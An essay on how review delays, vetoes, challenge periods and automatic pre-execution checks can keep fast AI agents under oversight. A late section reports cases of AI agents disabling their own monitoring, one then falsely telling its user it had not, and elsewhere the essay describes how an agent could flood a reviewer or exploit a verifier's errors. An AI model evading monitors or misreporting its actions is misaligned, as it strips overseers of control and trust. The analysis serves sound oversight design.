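In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of making a chatbot harder to use in a study with 24 participants. All six made the writing tasks longer and more demanding, but effects on memory varied. The extra effort was useful when people put it into the writing, but less so when it went into getting around the obstacle. This fits the main lesson of the Engage-to-Unlock study, that a delay gives people a chance to think but doesn't ensure they take it.

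Neither study tested AI agents, and requiring work does not transfer easily to them. A person who has written a position and an argument has probably thought about the subject, but a language model can produce both in a few seconds and may write an argument for whatever it was already going to do. A rule for agents would need a condition that they cannot meet just by writing, such as confirmation from the supplier's bank or approval from a separate reviewer.

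### Second votes and cascades

Italy's parliament must vote twice on constitutional amendments, at least three months apart, which tests whether a majority lasts. Two votes by agents running the same model on the same text are a much weaker test. Suppose randomness in an AI reviewer's answers leads it to approve a bad order one time in ten. Two separate runs would both approve it only one time in a hundred. But if a misleading sentence in the order leads the model to approve it every time, a hundred runs will all approve it, even if they are three months apart.

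Agents that can see one another's votes may agree for even worse reasons. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent picked four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Large groups on the same model produced nearly the same ranking when agents chose independently, but parallel groups ended up with different favourites when agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. When the list was also sorted by recommendations, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models.

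The researchers modelled the experiment on an earlier one with people. In that earlier experiment, songs' popularity moved closer to their underlying appeal as more people chose, so time helped somewhat. The agents' cascades were less self-correcting. The comparison is rough because the people downloaded real music, while the agents only read lyrics.

It is unclear whether better models will herd less. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and that GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were listed by popularity. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that judge a case in turn. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost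 none. One possible reason for the difference is that the song agents saw only numbers, while the judging agents saw one another's justifications. The position paper argues that capable models write authoritative justifications, which make it harder for the next agent to disagree.

In either case, agents should vote before seeing how the others voted. Using different models would also help, as long as they don't overlook the same things.

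### News from outside

Waiting for information still makes sense for agents when the information comes from a slower source. For example, a supplier's bankruptcy becomes public when a court announces it, no matter how quickly the firm's agents can read. But waiting helps only if the news reaches the agent and the agent acts on it.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested the last step with assistants that held a record of a future appointment. In one case, the user had booked a medical check-up for 6 May and returned on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. Apart from the date, the conversation was the same as it would have been on 5 May. Across 940 responses from five models, the agents reliably looked up the date, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still advised the user to prepare for it. The error disappeared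 when the researchers stated that the date had passed. Even then, the agent could not know whether the user had attended, and agents that stopped treating an appointment as upcoming often assumed without evidence that it had taken place.

Telling a model how much time has passed is apparently not enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared models' decisions about when to use a tool with people's preferences. Adding labels such as "2 minutes passed" to the messages made no difference for most of the 18 models, and improved the match by at most 4% for the rest. The model still has to work out what the time on such a label means for its task, whereas the statement about the appointment explained that. If the firm makes its buyer wait a day before a large order, it should also have software check what has changed and show the reviewer the result.

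An agent that can look up missing information itself needs enough time to do so, but not a fixed waiting period. *Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) models an agent that estimates how much each possible query would reduce its uncertainty, subtracts a penalty for the delay and network load, and acts once no query is worthwhile. In a simulated medical emergency, the patient's condition was 36 points better with this agent than with simpler ones. On their own, better rules for when to stop asking added at most 4 points, so the choice of what to ask mattered much more.

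### Notice, replacement, self-dealing and compliance

Suppose the firm's rule-maker plans to remove a supplier from the approved list and gives notice first. If the supplier has an agent, that agent can read the notice and object within seconds. A supplier run by people may need days, and even the agent may have to ask its owner what to do. The notice period has to give the slowest party with a real interest in the decision enough time to respond.

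Elections have no direct equivalent, because agents do not serve terms. The firm can replace its buyer in seconds, but a replacement with the same model and instructions will decide much as the old one did. People need time to notice a problem and choose a different model or write different instructions. If they review the agents every month, making rule changes wait for the next review provides some of the protection of an election. Sunrise amendments, which delay a rule until its author has left office, are less promising, because a replacement agent may have the same goals as the one that wrote the rule.

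Software can help detect self-dealing. If a buyer favours one supplier, a program can search an hour's orders for the pattern almost at once. Other evidence, such as an employee's complaint or a payment on next month's bank statement, arrives no faster than before, so a delay meant to catch self-dealing has to last until that evidence arrives.

Time to comply carries over best, because software also needs notice of a change. The buyer takes four steps, or about 11 seconds, to finish an order. If the rule-maker lowers the spending limit with 11 seconds' notice, the buyer can finish its current order under the old limit, but a supplier that has to change its packaging may need weeks.

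| Purpose of the delay | Does it carry over to agents? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling passion | Needs a substitute | A separate reviewer judges the action in a fresh context, with more computation if the answer can be worked out |
| Letting information arrive | Only through slower parties | Outside news arrives, and software puts it in front of the agent |
| Letting affected people notice and organise | Only through slower parties | The people affected, or the owners of their agents, read the notice and respond |
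| Testing a coalition | Needs a substitute | Agents on different models vote before seeing one another's votes |
| Changing officeholders | Only through slower parties | People review the agents and replace the model or its instructions |
| Exposing self-dealing | Only through slower parties | Outside evidence arrives, after software has searched the records |
| Giving time to comply or leave | Carries over | Agents finish work in progress within seconds, while people and goods take longer |

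## When a veto still works

A separate reviewer can replace a cooling-off period only if its objection arrives while it can still make a difference. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, argues that with fast AI agents it no longer will. Legislatures, courts and regulators all assume that they have time to deliberate, while agents make thousands of decisions in milliseconds. Rohde calls this a mismatch "not of values, but of tempo". Set out in steps, the case against the veto is this:

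1. The action finishes before the reviewer can respond.
2. A veto has to come before the action finishes.
3. Nobody can undo the action afterwards.

If all three statements are true, the reviewer can still object but cannot change the outcome. All three are true when an agent emails a trade secret to a competitor without asking anyone. For many other actions, designers can make at least one of them false.

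### Holding the action

An agent may decide on an order within three seconds, but software between the agent and the outside world can hold the order before it leaves the firm. *Faramesh* (2026) describes such a system, which permits, defers or denies each action an agent proposes. A deferred action stays suspended until a person approves or rejects it, a time limit expires or new information changes the decision.

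An agent can lose a permission while its action is on hold, so the system proposed in *Right to History* (2026) repeats all the checks after the action is approved. Without repeating them, the firm's buyer could get an order approved on Monday afternoon and place it on Tuesday, even if it broke a spending limit set on Monday night.

A hold fails if the agent can get around it. A purchasing agent that also has the password to a supplier's website can order there directly. Some actions lose their value if delayed. A trading program that tries to buy at a price available for a few microseconds gains nothing from an approval two seconds later, so holding its order amounts to refusing it. For most purchasing, a delay of a few seconds or even hours makes little difference.

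### Annulling the action later

A veto can still work after an action is finished. The American president has to veto a bill before it becomes law, but courts can strike down a law that has been in force for years. Striking something down afterward is most useful against rules and repeated actions. Suppose the rule-maker wrongly approves a supplier and the buyer sends it 600 orders in the next minute. A reviewer that then removes the supplier from the approved list prevents every later order, even if the firm never recovers the money for the first 600.

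Annulling a single completed action achieves much less unless someone can also reverse its effects. Rohde is right that an investigation finished in 2027 cannot undo what happened in 2025. So the second step of the argument depends heavily on the third.

### Making the action reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes by whether somebody could undo an agent's use of them. They come from 20 servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software.

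| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing outside | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | 115 |

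More than half of the 203 tools that change something are classed as irreversible, but these labels are drafts. Sufi rechecked 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft on 75. Sufi rated 67 as harder to undo and six as easier, so the table may understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

To restore the earlier state exactly, someone needs a full record of it and the authority to write it back. It also requires that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it, so restoring a backup cannot undo the leak of a secret.

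Even a successful restoration can erase other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. Undoing an action therefore gets harder as other people build on it, and a fast system gives them more to build on in the same amount of time.

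When the original state can't be restored, compensation may be good enough. *POLAR* (2026) traces several recent systems back to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step of a long task has a matching step that offsets it, and if the task fails, the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. The buyer might cancel the delivery, then ask for a refund, then release the budget, though the firm could still have to pay a cancellation fee.

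Software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). If the cut removes the agent's memory of a mistake, the agent may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) deals with this by restoring the agent and its working environment together while keeping information from the failed attempts.

Few systems can do any of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, describes rollback as "the rarest capability". Rollback of outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. For now, holding an action is usually safer than counting on reversing it later.

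### How long the review window must be

The review window is the time between the moment an action is announced to its reviewer and the point of no return, after which nobody can stop the action or fully undo it. A veto can work only if

review window ≥ time to notice + time to judge + time to deliver the objection

A veto on a single order works if the reviewer can cancel the order before it becomes final, however fast the buyer is. Suppose a supplier accepts cancellations for ten minutes after it receives an order. A person who sees the order after two minutes, spends three minutes judging it and needs ten seconds to cancel has plenty of time. But if the supplier delivers a digital product within one second, even an AI reviewer that needs two seconds is too slow.

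*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for a blockchain on which AI agents buy services from one another, sets a review window of one hour. A computer that monitors the network needs one to five minutes to fetch the data behind a disputed result, less than a minute to recompute the result, less than another minute to build a proof of the error, and up to five minutes to get the proof onto the blockchain. These steps take about 8 to 12 minutes in total, and the rest of the hour allows for outages and restarts.

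One proposed system allows four hours for disputes between two agents that deal with each other directly, because both agents' software may be offline at once. Allowing for outages is sensible, since a reviewer that usually notices a problem in a second may take hours after a crash. But nobody has yet run the full system, so the four-hour figure is an estimate.

### How many actions a reviewer can cover

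A long enough window for one order doesn't help if the reviewer never reaches that order. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition for review to keep up as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a given period, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewing time available in that period. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers can cover only a share C/(V × L) of the items.

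The firm's buyer sends ten orders a second, or 36,000 an hour. In that hour, one AI reviewer that takes two seconds per order can check 1,800 of them, or 5%. A person who takes three minutes to look into each order properly can check 20, or about 0.06%.

Checking 5% of orders is still useful against a fault that affects every order. A reviewer who can recognise the fault will find it in the first order they check, and the firm can stop the buyer within a few seconds. But a single bad order has a 95% chance of getting through unchecked. The reviewer is then auditing a sample and no longer has a veto over each order.

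Reviewers could instead spend less time on each item. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners receive promotions that reduce their time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

Twenty AI reviewers working in parallel would restore full coverage, but they would have no spare capacity for a burst of orders, and each check would still take two seconds. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) points out that reviewers on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Human review of every order would require 1,800 people on duty at once.

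Adding reviewers may not work for long if the load keeps growing. In Naito's model, a load that grows by 30% a year overtakes a fixed amount of reviewing time, and doubling that time delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito had in mind patents, court cases and academic peer review, where a qualified person must answer for the result. A firm can add AI reviewers much faster than a patent office can train examiners, but someone still has to check that the AI reviewers do the job well.

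The firm can also reduce the load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A single AI reviewer could keep up only if the buyer slowed to one order every two seconds.

Another possibility is to review only some kinds of order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. If one order in twenty were impossible to cancel, a single AI reviewer could just about check them all while the buyer continued at full speed, whereas a person could check only one in every 1,800 orders.

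### Four forms of veto

Vetoes differ in when they apply and in what happens if the reviewer says nothing.

| Form | If the reviewer says nothing | Effect of an objection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior assent | The action does not run | Stops the action | An absent reviewer blocks everything |
| Suspensive veto | The action runs as planned | Postpones the action | The delay is wasted if nobody uses it |
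| Objection window | The action runs when the window closes | Stops the action | An objection may not get through in time |
| Later annulment | The action has already run and stands | Cancels the action and reverses what it can | Some effects are permanent |

Requiring prior approval gives the most protection and suits orders that the firm cannot cancel. It also lets the reviewer block an order by ignoring it, which the US president cannot do with most bills.

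A suspensive veto, like the one the House of Lords holds over most bills, is useful when an objection would prompt someone to look for more evidence. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which covers vetoes over research, recommends that a veto be open to appeal. A veto can also state the conditions for lifting it or a date for reviewing it. The firm's reviewer might suspend an order until the supplier's bank confirms the account number, with a second review the next morning if the bank has not replied.

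An objection window is the form of veto that requires the least work from the reviewer, because the reviewer only has to respond to the orders it opposes. It is also the form most likely to fail unnoticed.

### What silence means

If the firm hears nothing from its reviewer, it can't tell why from the silence alone. The reviewer may have read the order and found nothing wrong. It may also still be reading, have crashed, or never have received the order, or its objection may be stuck on the network.

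Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when a group of computer processes must agree on a yes-or-no answer, and even one may stop without warning, no procedure can guarantee that the others will ever decide. The result assumes that every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time, and that the processes share no clock.

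The proof starts from a situation in which both answers are still possible. It then shows that, whichever message is due next, some order of events delivers it and leaves both answers possible. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives but no process ever decides. The processes cannot avoid this by ignoring one that has gone quiet, because they cannot tell a dead process from a very slow one. Fischer and colleagues conclude that every procedure of this kind has a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow process can make all the others wait indefinitely.

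Vetoes are still possible. Real systems have clocks, and Fischer and colleagues say that practical solutions exist under more realistic assumptions about timing. The usual solution is a deadline. A deadline ends the wait, but the firm still doesn't know why the reviewer was silent, so it has to decide in advance how to treat silence.

Some agent systems reject an action when the time for review runs out, and others let it go ahead. In *Right to History*, the time limit is optional, and the system rejects the action if the limit expires. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), agents propose changes to the roles on their own team. A proposal passes review once a majority of the other agents who took part in the task have commented. Without a majority, it still passes 180 seconds after its last edit, and the system records the missing comments as non-responses. A working agent could take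 more than 60 steps in 180 seconds, so an agent that hasn't commented by then is unlikely to be just slow. But it may have failed, in which case the proposal can pass without its review.

Suppose 1% of the firm's reviews miss their deadline. If the firm blocks those orders by default, it loses or delays 360 orders an hour, most of them probably harmless. If it approves them by default, 360 unreviewed orders an hour go out. A dishonest agent could raise that number by flooding the reviewer with trivial orders just before the one it wants to get through.

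### Challenge periods on blockchains

The largest working systems that treat silence as consent are optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it. Anyone may challenge a posted result during a challenge period. Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, confirms the result if no challenge succeeds by the end of that period. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value secured by the three leading rollups in February 2025 at more than $30 billion.

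The major rollups set their challenge periods at about a week. L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, explains in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* that the dispute itself needs only one day, though people often assume it takes the whole period. The other six days guard against an attack in which most of Ethereum's validators, the computers that approve its blocks, exclude challenges. L2BEAT allows one day to detect such an attack and five for people to agree on and install new software that expels the attackers. Most of the period is therefore reserved for getting a challenge through, and its length depends on how quickly people can organise.

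L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered its minimum challenge period to five days for rollups that have not yet reached the most decentralised stage. That figure allows four days for network failures and one day for bribery, but does not account for attacks by a majority of validators. The four days are eight times the 12-hour limit that others had suggested based on Ethereum's worst past incidents.

Berger and colleagues analysed the bribery. An attacker pays whoever assembles each block to leave out the defender's messages, and the defender offers a fee to have them included. Let T be the number of blocks in the window, N the number of messages the defender must get through and D the defender's budget. In the simplest version of their model, the attacker can be sure of winning only with a budget of at least

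D × (T − N + 1)/N

Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. If the defender needs to get one message through within a day, the attacker needs 7,200 times the defender's budget, because the attacker has to win every block and the defender only one. This matches L2BEAT's example, in which a fee of about $14 million is enough to counter $100 billion in bribes. If the dispute takes 35 messages from the defender, as L2BEAT estimates for one common design, the attacker needs only about 205 times the defender's budget. An objection that takes fewer messages is therefore both quicker and harder to block.

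By these standards, the one-hour window in *AGNT2* is short. It allows for outages, but if most validators on the underlying blockchain refused to accept objections, an hour would not be nearly enough to replace them.

The end of the objection window needs protection too. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) notes that blocking an objection costs much less when the last move comes close to the deadline. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* describes a default extra 40 minutes for participants to finish a last-minute challenge. Many rollups also time disputes like a chess game. Each side's clock runs only on its own turn, so an attacker cannot use up the defender's time by stalling.

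Some designers have tried to check whether silence means that nobody objects or that objections are being blocked. *Reducing challenge times in rollups* proposed a "censorship oracle", a program that tests for blocked messages. One version reported censorship if more than 34 blocks were missing in 688 slots, a little over two hours. According to L2BEAT, work on it stopped in 2024 because attackers could have exploited it. SilentCicero, writing on an Ethereum research forum, proposed that watchers check in actively, which might cut the wait to a few blocks.

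If the firm's reviewer checked in every second, the firm would know that the reviewer was running and that its messages were arriving, but not whether it had read a particular order. To know that, the firm would need a confirmation for each order, which would be very close to requiring prior assent.

Positive evidence can also shorten the window. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* describes a window of five days, down from seven, for results on the Base rollup backed by one proof, and one day when two different kinds of proof agree. The firm could similarly give a large order a short window if the supplier's bank and a second reviewer had both confirmed it, and a long one otherwise.

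Rollups also show that the delay can be placed where money leaves the system. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that transactions inside a rollup can be confirmed quickly, while withdrawals to Ethereum must usually wait for the challenge period. An agent can therefore trade inside the rollup without pausing. Similarly, the firm's buyer could place orders at full speed while the bank held each payment until the next day, if suppliers agreed to ship before they were paid.

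### Actions that leave no window

A blockchain transaction can contain many steps that either all take effect or all fail, and no one can intervene between them. This indivisibility is often useful. Ruan and Zhang want it for jobs that involve several agents, so that a customer who needs five services pays for all of them or none.

An agent also removes the review window if it borrows money, buys votes, passes a proposal and carries it out in one unannounced transaction. The reviewer then learns of the plan only after it is too late to stop it. A faster reviewer makes no difference, because noticing, judging and objecting all take some time. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain governance, Kiayias and Lazos (2022) mention the attack on a project called Beanstalk, in which somebody used a loan to obtain a majority of votes and quickly put a malicious proposal into effect.

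The remedy is to announce a change some time before carrying it out. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (Stiehle, Inozemtsev and Weber, 2026) describes a system with an optional timelock, software that blocks an approved change until a set time. People who object can use the delay to respond or withdraw their money. The system also calculates the new program's address from its code, so altering the code after the vote would change the address. Reviewers can therefore be sure that the program they examined is the one that will run.

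The execution can still be indivisible after a delay for objections. For example, the firm's buyer could announce a bundle of five services, wait an hour and then buy all five in a single transaction. If the deal would disappear within that hour, the only veto left is an automatic test inside the transaction, which somebody has to write before knowing what the agent will try to do.

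## Checks written in advance and run by machine

The firm can test ordinary orders automatically too. A pre-execution check is an automatic test that an action must pass before it runs. If the firm lets its buyer spend up to $5,000 per order with any approved supplier, software can compare each order with that rule in milliseconds, so every order is checked and none has to wait for a reviewer.

People can still take their time writing the rule. If a manager spends forty hours on it and the AI buyer then places 26 million orders over thirty days of nonstop running, the drafting time averages about six milliseconds per order. A person judging each order separately would need about three minutes per order. A legislature does something similar when it sets a speed limit instead of deciding how fast each driver may go. But a mistake in the rule affects all 26 million orders.

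### Contracts that software can apply

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design published in November 2026. Existing technical standards can show that an agent has permission to use a computer system, but not whose legal authority it is acting under. The architecture's main safeguard is the legal interlock, software that tests an agent's actions against legal documents before they take effect. For the firm's buyer, it would work like this:

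1. The firm registers the buyer, and the registry links it to the firm as the legal person responsible for it.
2. The firm writes a mandate in ordinary legal language and pairs some of the clauses with code.
3. When the buyer proposes an order, the interlock confirms that the running system is the one the firm registered.
4. The interlock tests the order against the mandate and any contract with the supplier.
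5. It allows the order, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to the service that holds the buyer's current legal status.
6. It enforces the verdict and records which version of each clause it applied.

The code does not have to restate the legal clause. In one of the paper's examples, a contract requires an agent to act "as a good agent". The matching code makes the agent ask for instructions five times a day on how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. An agent could obey the code and still break the clause. A court can decide later whether it did, or the contract can name an evaluator (a person, a model or a combination) to judge the action against the wording before it is taken. Code always gives the same result for the same input, so an auditor can rerun it. A language model's result may vary, and using one adds a second or more.

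For especially serious actions, the interlocks of several parties must all allow the action. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. Outside emergencies, a commander could mobilise fifty or more armoured troops only by matching one half of the tally with the ruler's half.

The interlock usually checks a local copy of the rules, so it does not have to contact a central service before each action. But permissions can go out of date. If the firm withdraws the buyer's authority, a supplier that has not yet received the news can keep accepting orders until the buyer's credential expires. At ten orders a second, it could accept 600 orders if the credential lasts a minute and 36,000 if it lasts an hour.

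Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured the delay that the interlock adds, and their simulations of how much harm it prevents are still running. The most relevant results they cite come from Australian researchers who put fixed software around language models that give public-sector advice. The software narrowed the range of refusal rates across ten models from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9 and made every model more accurate about when to refuse. A small model inside the software did better on this measure than any of the leading models without it. But these results concern advice, and a follow-up study explicitly excluded agents from its recommendations.

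### Predicting the result before acting

Software can check a spending limit by reading the order, but some rules concern what an action will cause, so the software has to predict the effect. Ghoroghi gives a hypothetical example set in an office building on a summer afternoon. The checking software, called the verifier, contains a simplified model of how the building heats up.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
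| 13:20:00 | The electricity grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kilowatts less from 14:00 to 16:00, with an answer due within 60 seconds |
| 13:20:15 | The building operator's agent proposes running the cooling water three degrees warmer, which would save 150 kilowatts |
| 13:20:19 | The verifier refuses and returns its reasons |
| 13:20:47 | The verifier has accepted a revised plan to cool the building early and then run the water two degrees warmer, saving 120 kilowatts |

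The verifier predicted that the original plan would heat the top floor to 27.5°C. The building's rules set a limit of 28°C, and changing that limit requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature. The model's stated margin of error was one degree either way, so the verifier used the worst case, 28.5°C, and rejected the plan. The revised plan's worst case was 27.9°C.

This caution can block harmless plans. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution and 95% of them are within one degree, the original plan had only about a 16% chance of breaking the ceiling. If the ceiling had been the only rule, the verifier would have blocked a plan that would probably have been fine. The plan also broke a lower limit of 27°C, which the tenants' agent had already relaxed by a degree. A narrower margin would let through more harmless plans, but also more that overheat the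 tenants. Ghoroghi chose the one-degree margin only as an illustration and notes that real models often need a wider one.

The verifier blocks only some of the actions that might break a rule. Ghoroghi would enforce the building's carbon limit by checking the meters afterwards, because one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast. Overheating warrants a block because it immediately harms people who have no chance to renegotiate, and because the verifier can predict it within seconds.

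On a blockchain, a checker can test an action by simulating it first. Linea's *Write and deploy assertions* describes this on Linea, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The owners of a blockchain program write rules called assertions. When somebody submits a transaction, the sequencer, which decides the order of transactions, first passes it to a separate checker. The checker simulates the transaction, compares the state of the blockchain before and after, and applies the assertions. If the transaction passes them all, the sequencer adds it to a block. If it fails any, the sequencer drops it without running it.

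An assertion might forbid any change in who owns a program or, in an example from Linea, stop the value of a pool of funds from unexpectedly falling below a threshold. *Credible Blocks* explains that each application sets its own rules, and that the checker keeps the extra work small by running only the rules of the applications a transaction touches.

Assertions can therefore stop some actions that leave a human reviewer no time. A simulation would show the result of a transaction like the Beanstalk attack before any of it took effect, but somebody would need to have already written a rule against it. An attacker may also be able to evade a rule that applies only to single transactions, for example by moving a price 4% several times when the rule forbids moving it more than 5% in one transaction.

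These designs check actions quickly but slow some changes to the rules. A new assertion on Linea takes effect only after a timelock. The delay lets users see the rule before it binds them, but a project that discovers a weakness has to wait for a new assertion to protect it. Blycha and colleagues would let a learning program narrow an agent's authority at once, within agreed bounds, but would require a responsible person to approve any widening. The bounds matter because an agent that refuses too much may break its owner's contracts.

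### Limits on automated traders

Financial regulators have required pre-execution checks for years. Rule 15c3-5 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls on orders. These must stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

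The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to set price limits, maximum order sizes, and caps on how many messages they send and how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches its cap on repeats, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

Neither rule limits how long a check may take. An order can't leave until it passes, so a slow check mainly hurts the trader who is waiting. The time limits apply to supervision. Under the EU regulation, monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the US rule requires supervisors to receive reports of completed trades immediately. In five seconds, the firm's buyer would send 50 orders, and a trading program could make about 170,000 round trips to an exchange, so an alert can't replace a check made before an order is sent.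 A circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a price has moved too far, doesn't prevent the first losses either.

Writing down a limit is not enough if the software doesn't enforce it. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account involved but had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

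### Cases nobody foresaw

A check written in advance can allow harmful actions that the people who wrote it never considered. Blycha and colleagues discuss an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent uses dubious practices to run an online business profitably. A spending limit and a list of approved partners would not stop the agent from misleading customers about prices.

People exploit such gaps deliberately. Schneider observes in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that when rules are clear, somebody will find a way to violate their spirit for private gain. Ghoroghi expects the same problem with the verifier, since agents that know where its model is wrong can exploit the errors.

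A check can also block something harmless. Suppose the firm's boiler fails in January and the replacement part costs $6,000. The $5,000 limit stops the order, although any manager would approve it. The check can pass such cases to a person, but only if they are rare. At 36,000 orders an hour, if one in a thousand needs a person, 36 arrive each hour, and one reviewer has time for only 20.

Somebody also needs the power to overrule a bad refusal. The EU regulation lets a trading firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, once its risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. Ghoroghi proposes an appeal to people independent of the verifier, and compensation if the verifier's error caused the refusal.

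A language model can apply a written rule to a case that the rule's writers didn't foresee. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents consult written rules before every consequential action, then go ahead, change their plan or ask a person. The rules have four layers, which cover the whole organisation, the workflow, the individual agent and the situation. Bandara and colleagues argue that people comply more reliably with principles they have internalised than with rules enforced from outside, and they expect agents to be similar. But they acknowledge that a model doesn't internalise rules as people do. It may judge the same case differently on different runs, and a manipulated input can lead it to break a rule.

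This makes a model a poor choice as the only check on a hard spending limit, which code can enforce exactly. A model may still help judge whether an advertisement is misleading, where exact code would miss too much. Schneider used to favour fixed software as the foundation for governing online communities, but now thinks, reluctantly, that an agent following a plain-language constitution may be more practical. Some fixed checks could remain, such as a supermajority vote that overrules the agent.

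### Who checks the checker

A verifier with a faulty sensor may repeatedly block safe plans or approve dangerous ones. Ghoroghi wants verifiers to publish their margins of error and log their model version, calibration dates and past mistakes, so that auditors can find the cause of such errors. An audit can take weeks without delaying any action, but the fault keeps affecting decisions until the auditors find it.

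The Autonomy Under Law Architecture also uses the other party to a deal as a check. If the firm and its supplier both have interlocks, each interlock tests the transaction separately, and software compares their records. A mismatch would expose a single compromised interlock, but usually only after the transaction has gone through. For the most serious actions, the parties can require both interlocks to approve before the action goes ahead.

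This does not help when an action involves no outside party with an interlock, or when the two sides collude. An interlock could also forge or suppress its own records. Blycha and colleagues list these weaknesses and say the design still needs a formal account of the attacks it can withstand.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

The supervised branch may also weaken the check. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents did this during ordinary work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. Another removed a monitoring component while moving a program, then falsely told the user it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

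OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard, but it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the two incidents among its most severe. The company is working to make monitoring harder to disable and is developing tests for whether models tend to evade it.

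The right remedy depends on why an agent removes a monitor. If it does so only because this seems to be part of the job, clearer instructions and a lock on the relevant code may be enough. If it tends to evade monitoring, it may look for a way around the lock. Either way, an agent should not be able to edit its own check. The legal interlock can meet this requirement because its operator can place it where the agent has no access.

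It also helps if actions cannot run without the check. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that its monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it. An agent monitored this way can keep working if the monitor disappears, and people may not notice for some time. In Ghoroghi's building, every command to the equipment must pass through the verifier, so removing the verifier would stop the agent's work. The disadvantage is that an accidental failure of the verifier would stop it too.

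### Resistance from people

Even a check that nobody can bypass may lack the friction that human government depends on. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, the law professor Michael Livermore argued that too much efficiency may be incompatible with liberal democracy. Officials argue with one another, question their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. In Livermore's view, this friction protects people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power, even when an elected government gives the orders.

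Livermore distinguishes "algocracy", in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, from "algoarchy", in which the places where officials could resist have disappeared. Keeping a person in the process is not enough to prevent algoarchy, because isolated workers who click "approve" have formal control but no colleagues to argue with and little chance of changing the decision.

One of Livermore's examples resembles the firm's purchasing system. Albania has announced that an AI system will select the winners of all government supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks automation may be defensible there because corruption is a recognised problem. But officials can also use contracts to bring a new community into political life or to build alliances against the governing coalition, and a system designed to stop favouritism might prevent this too.

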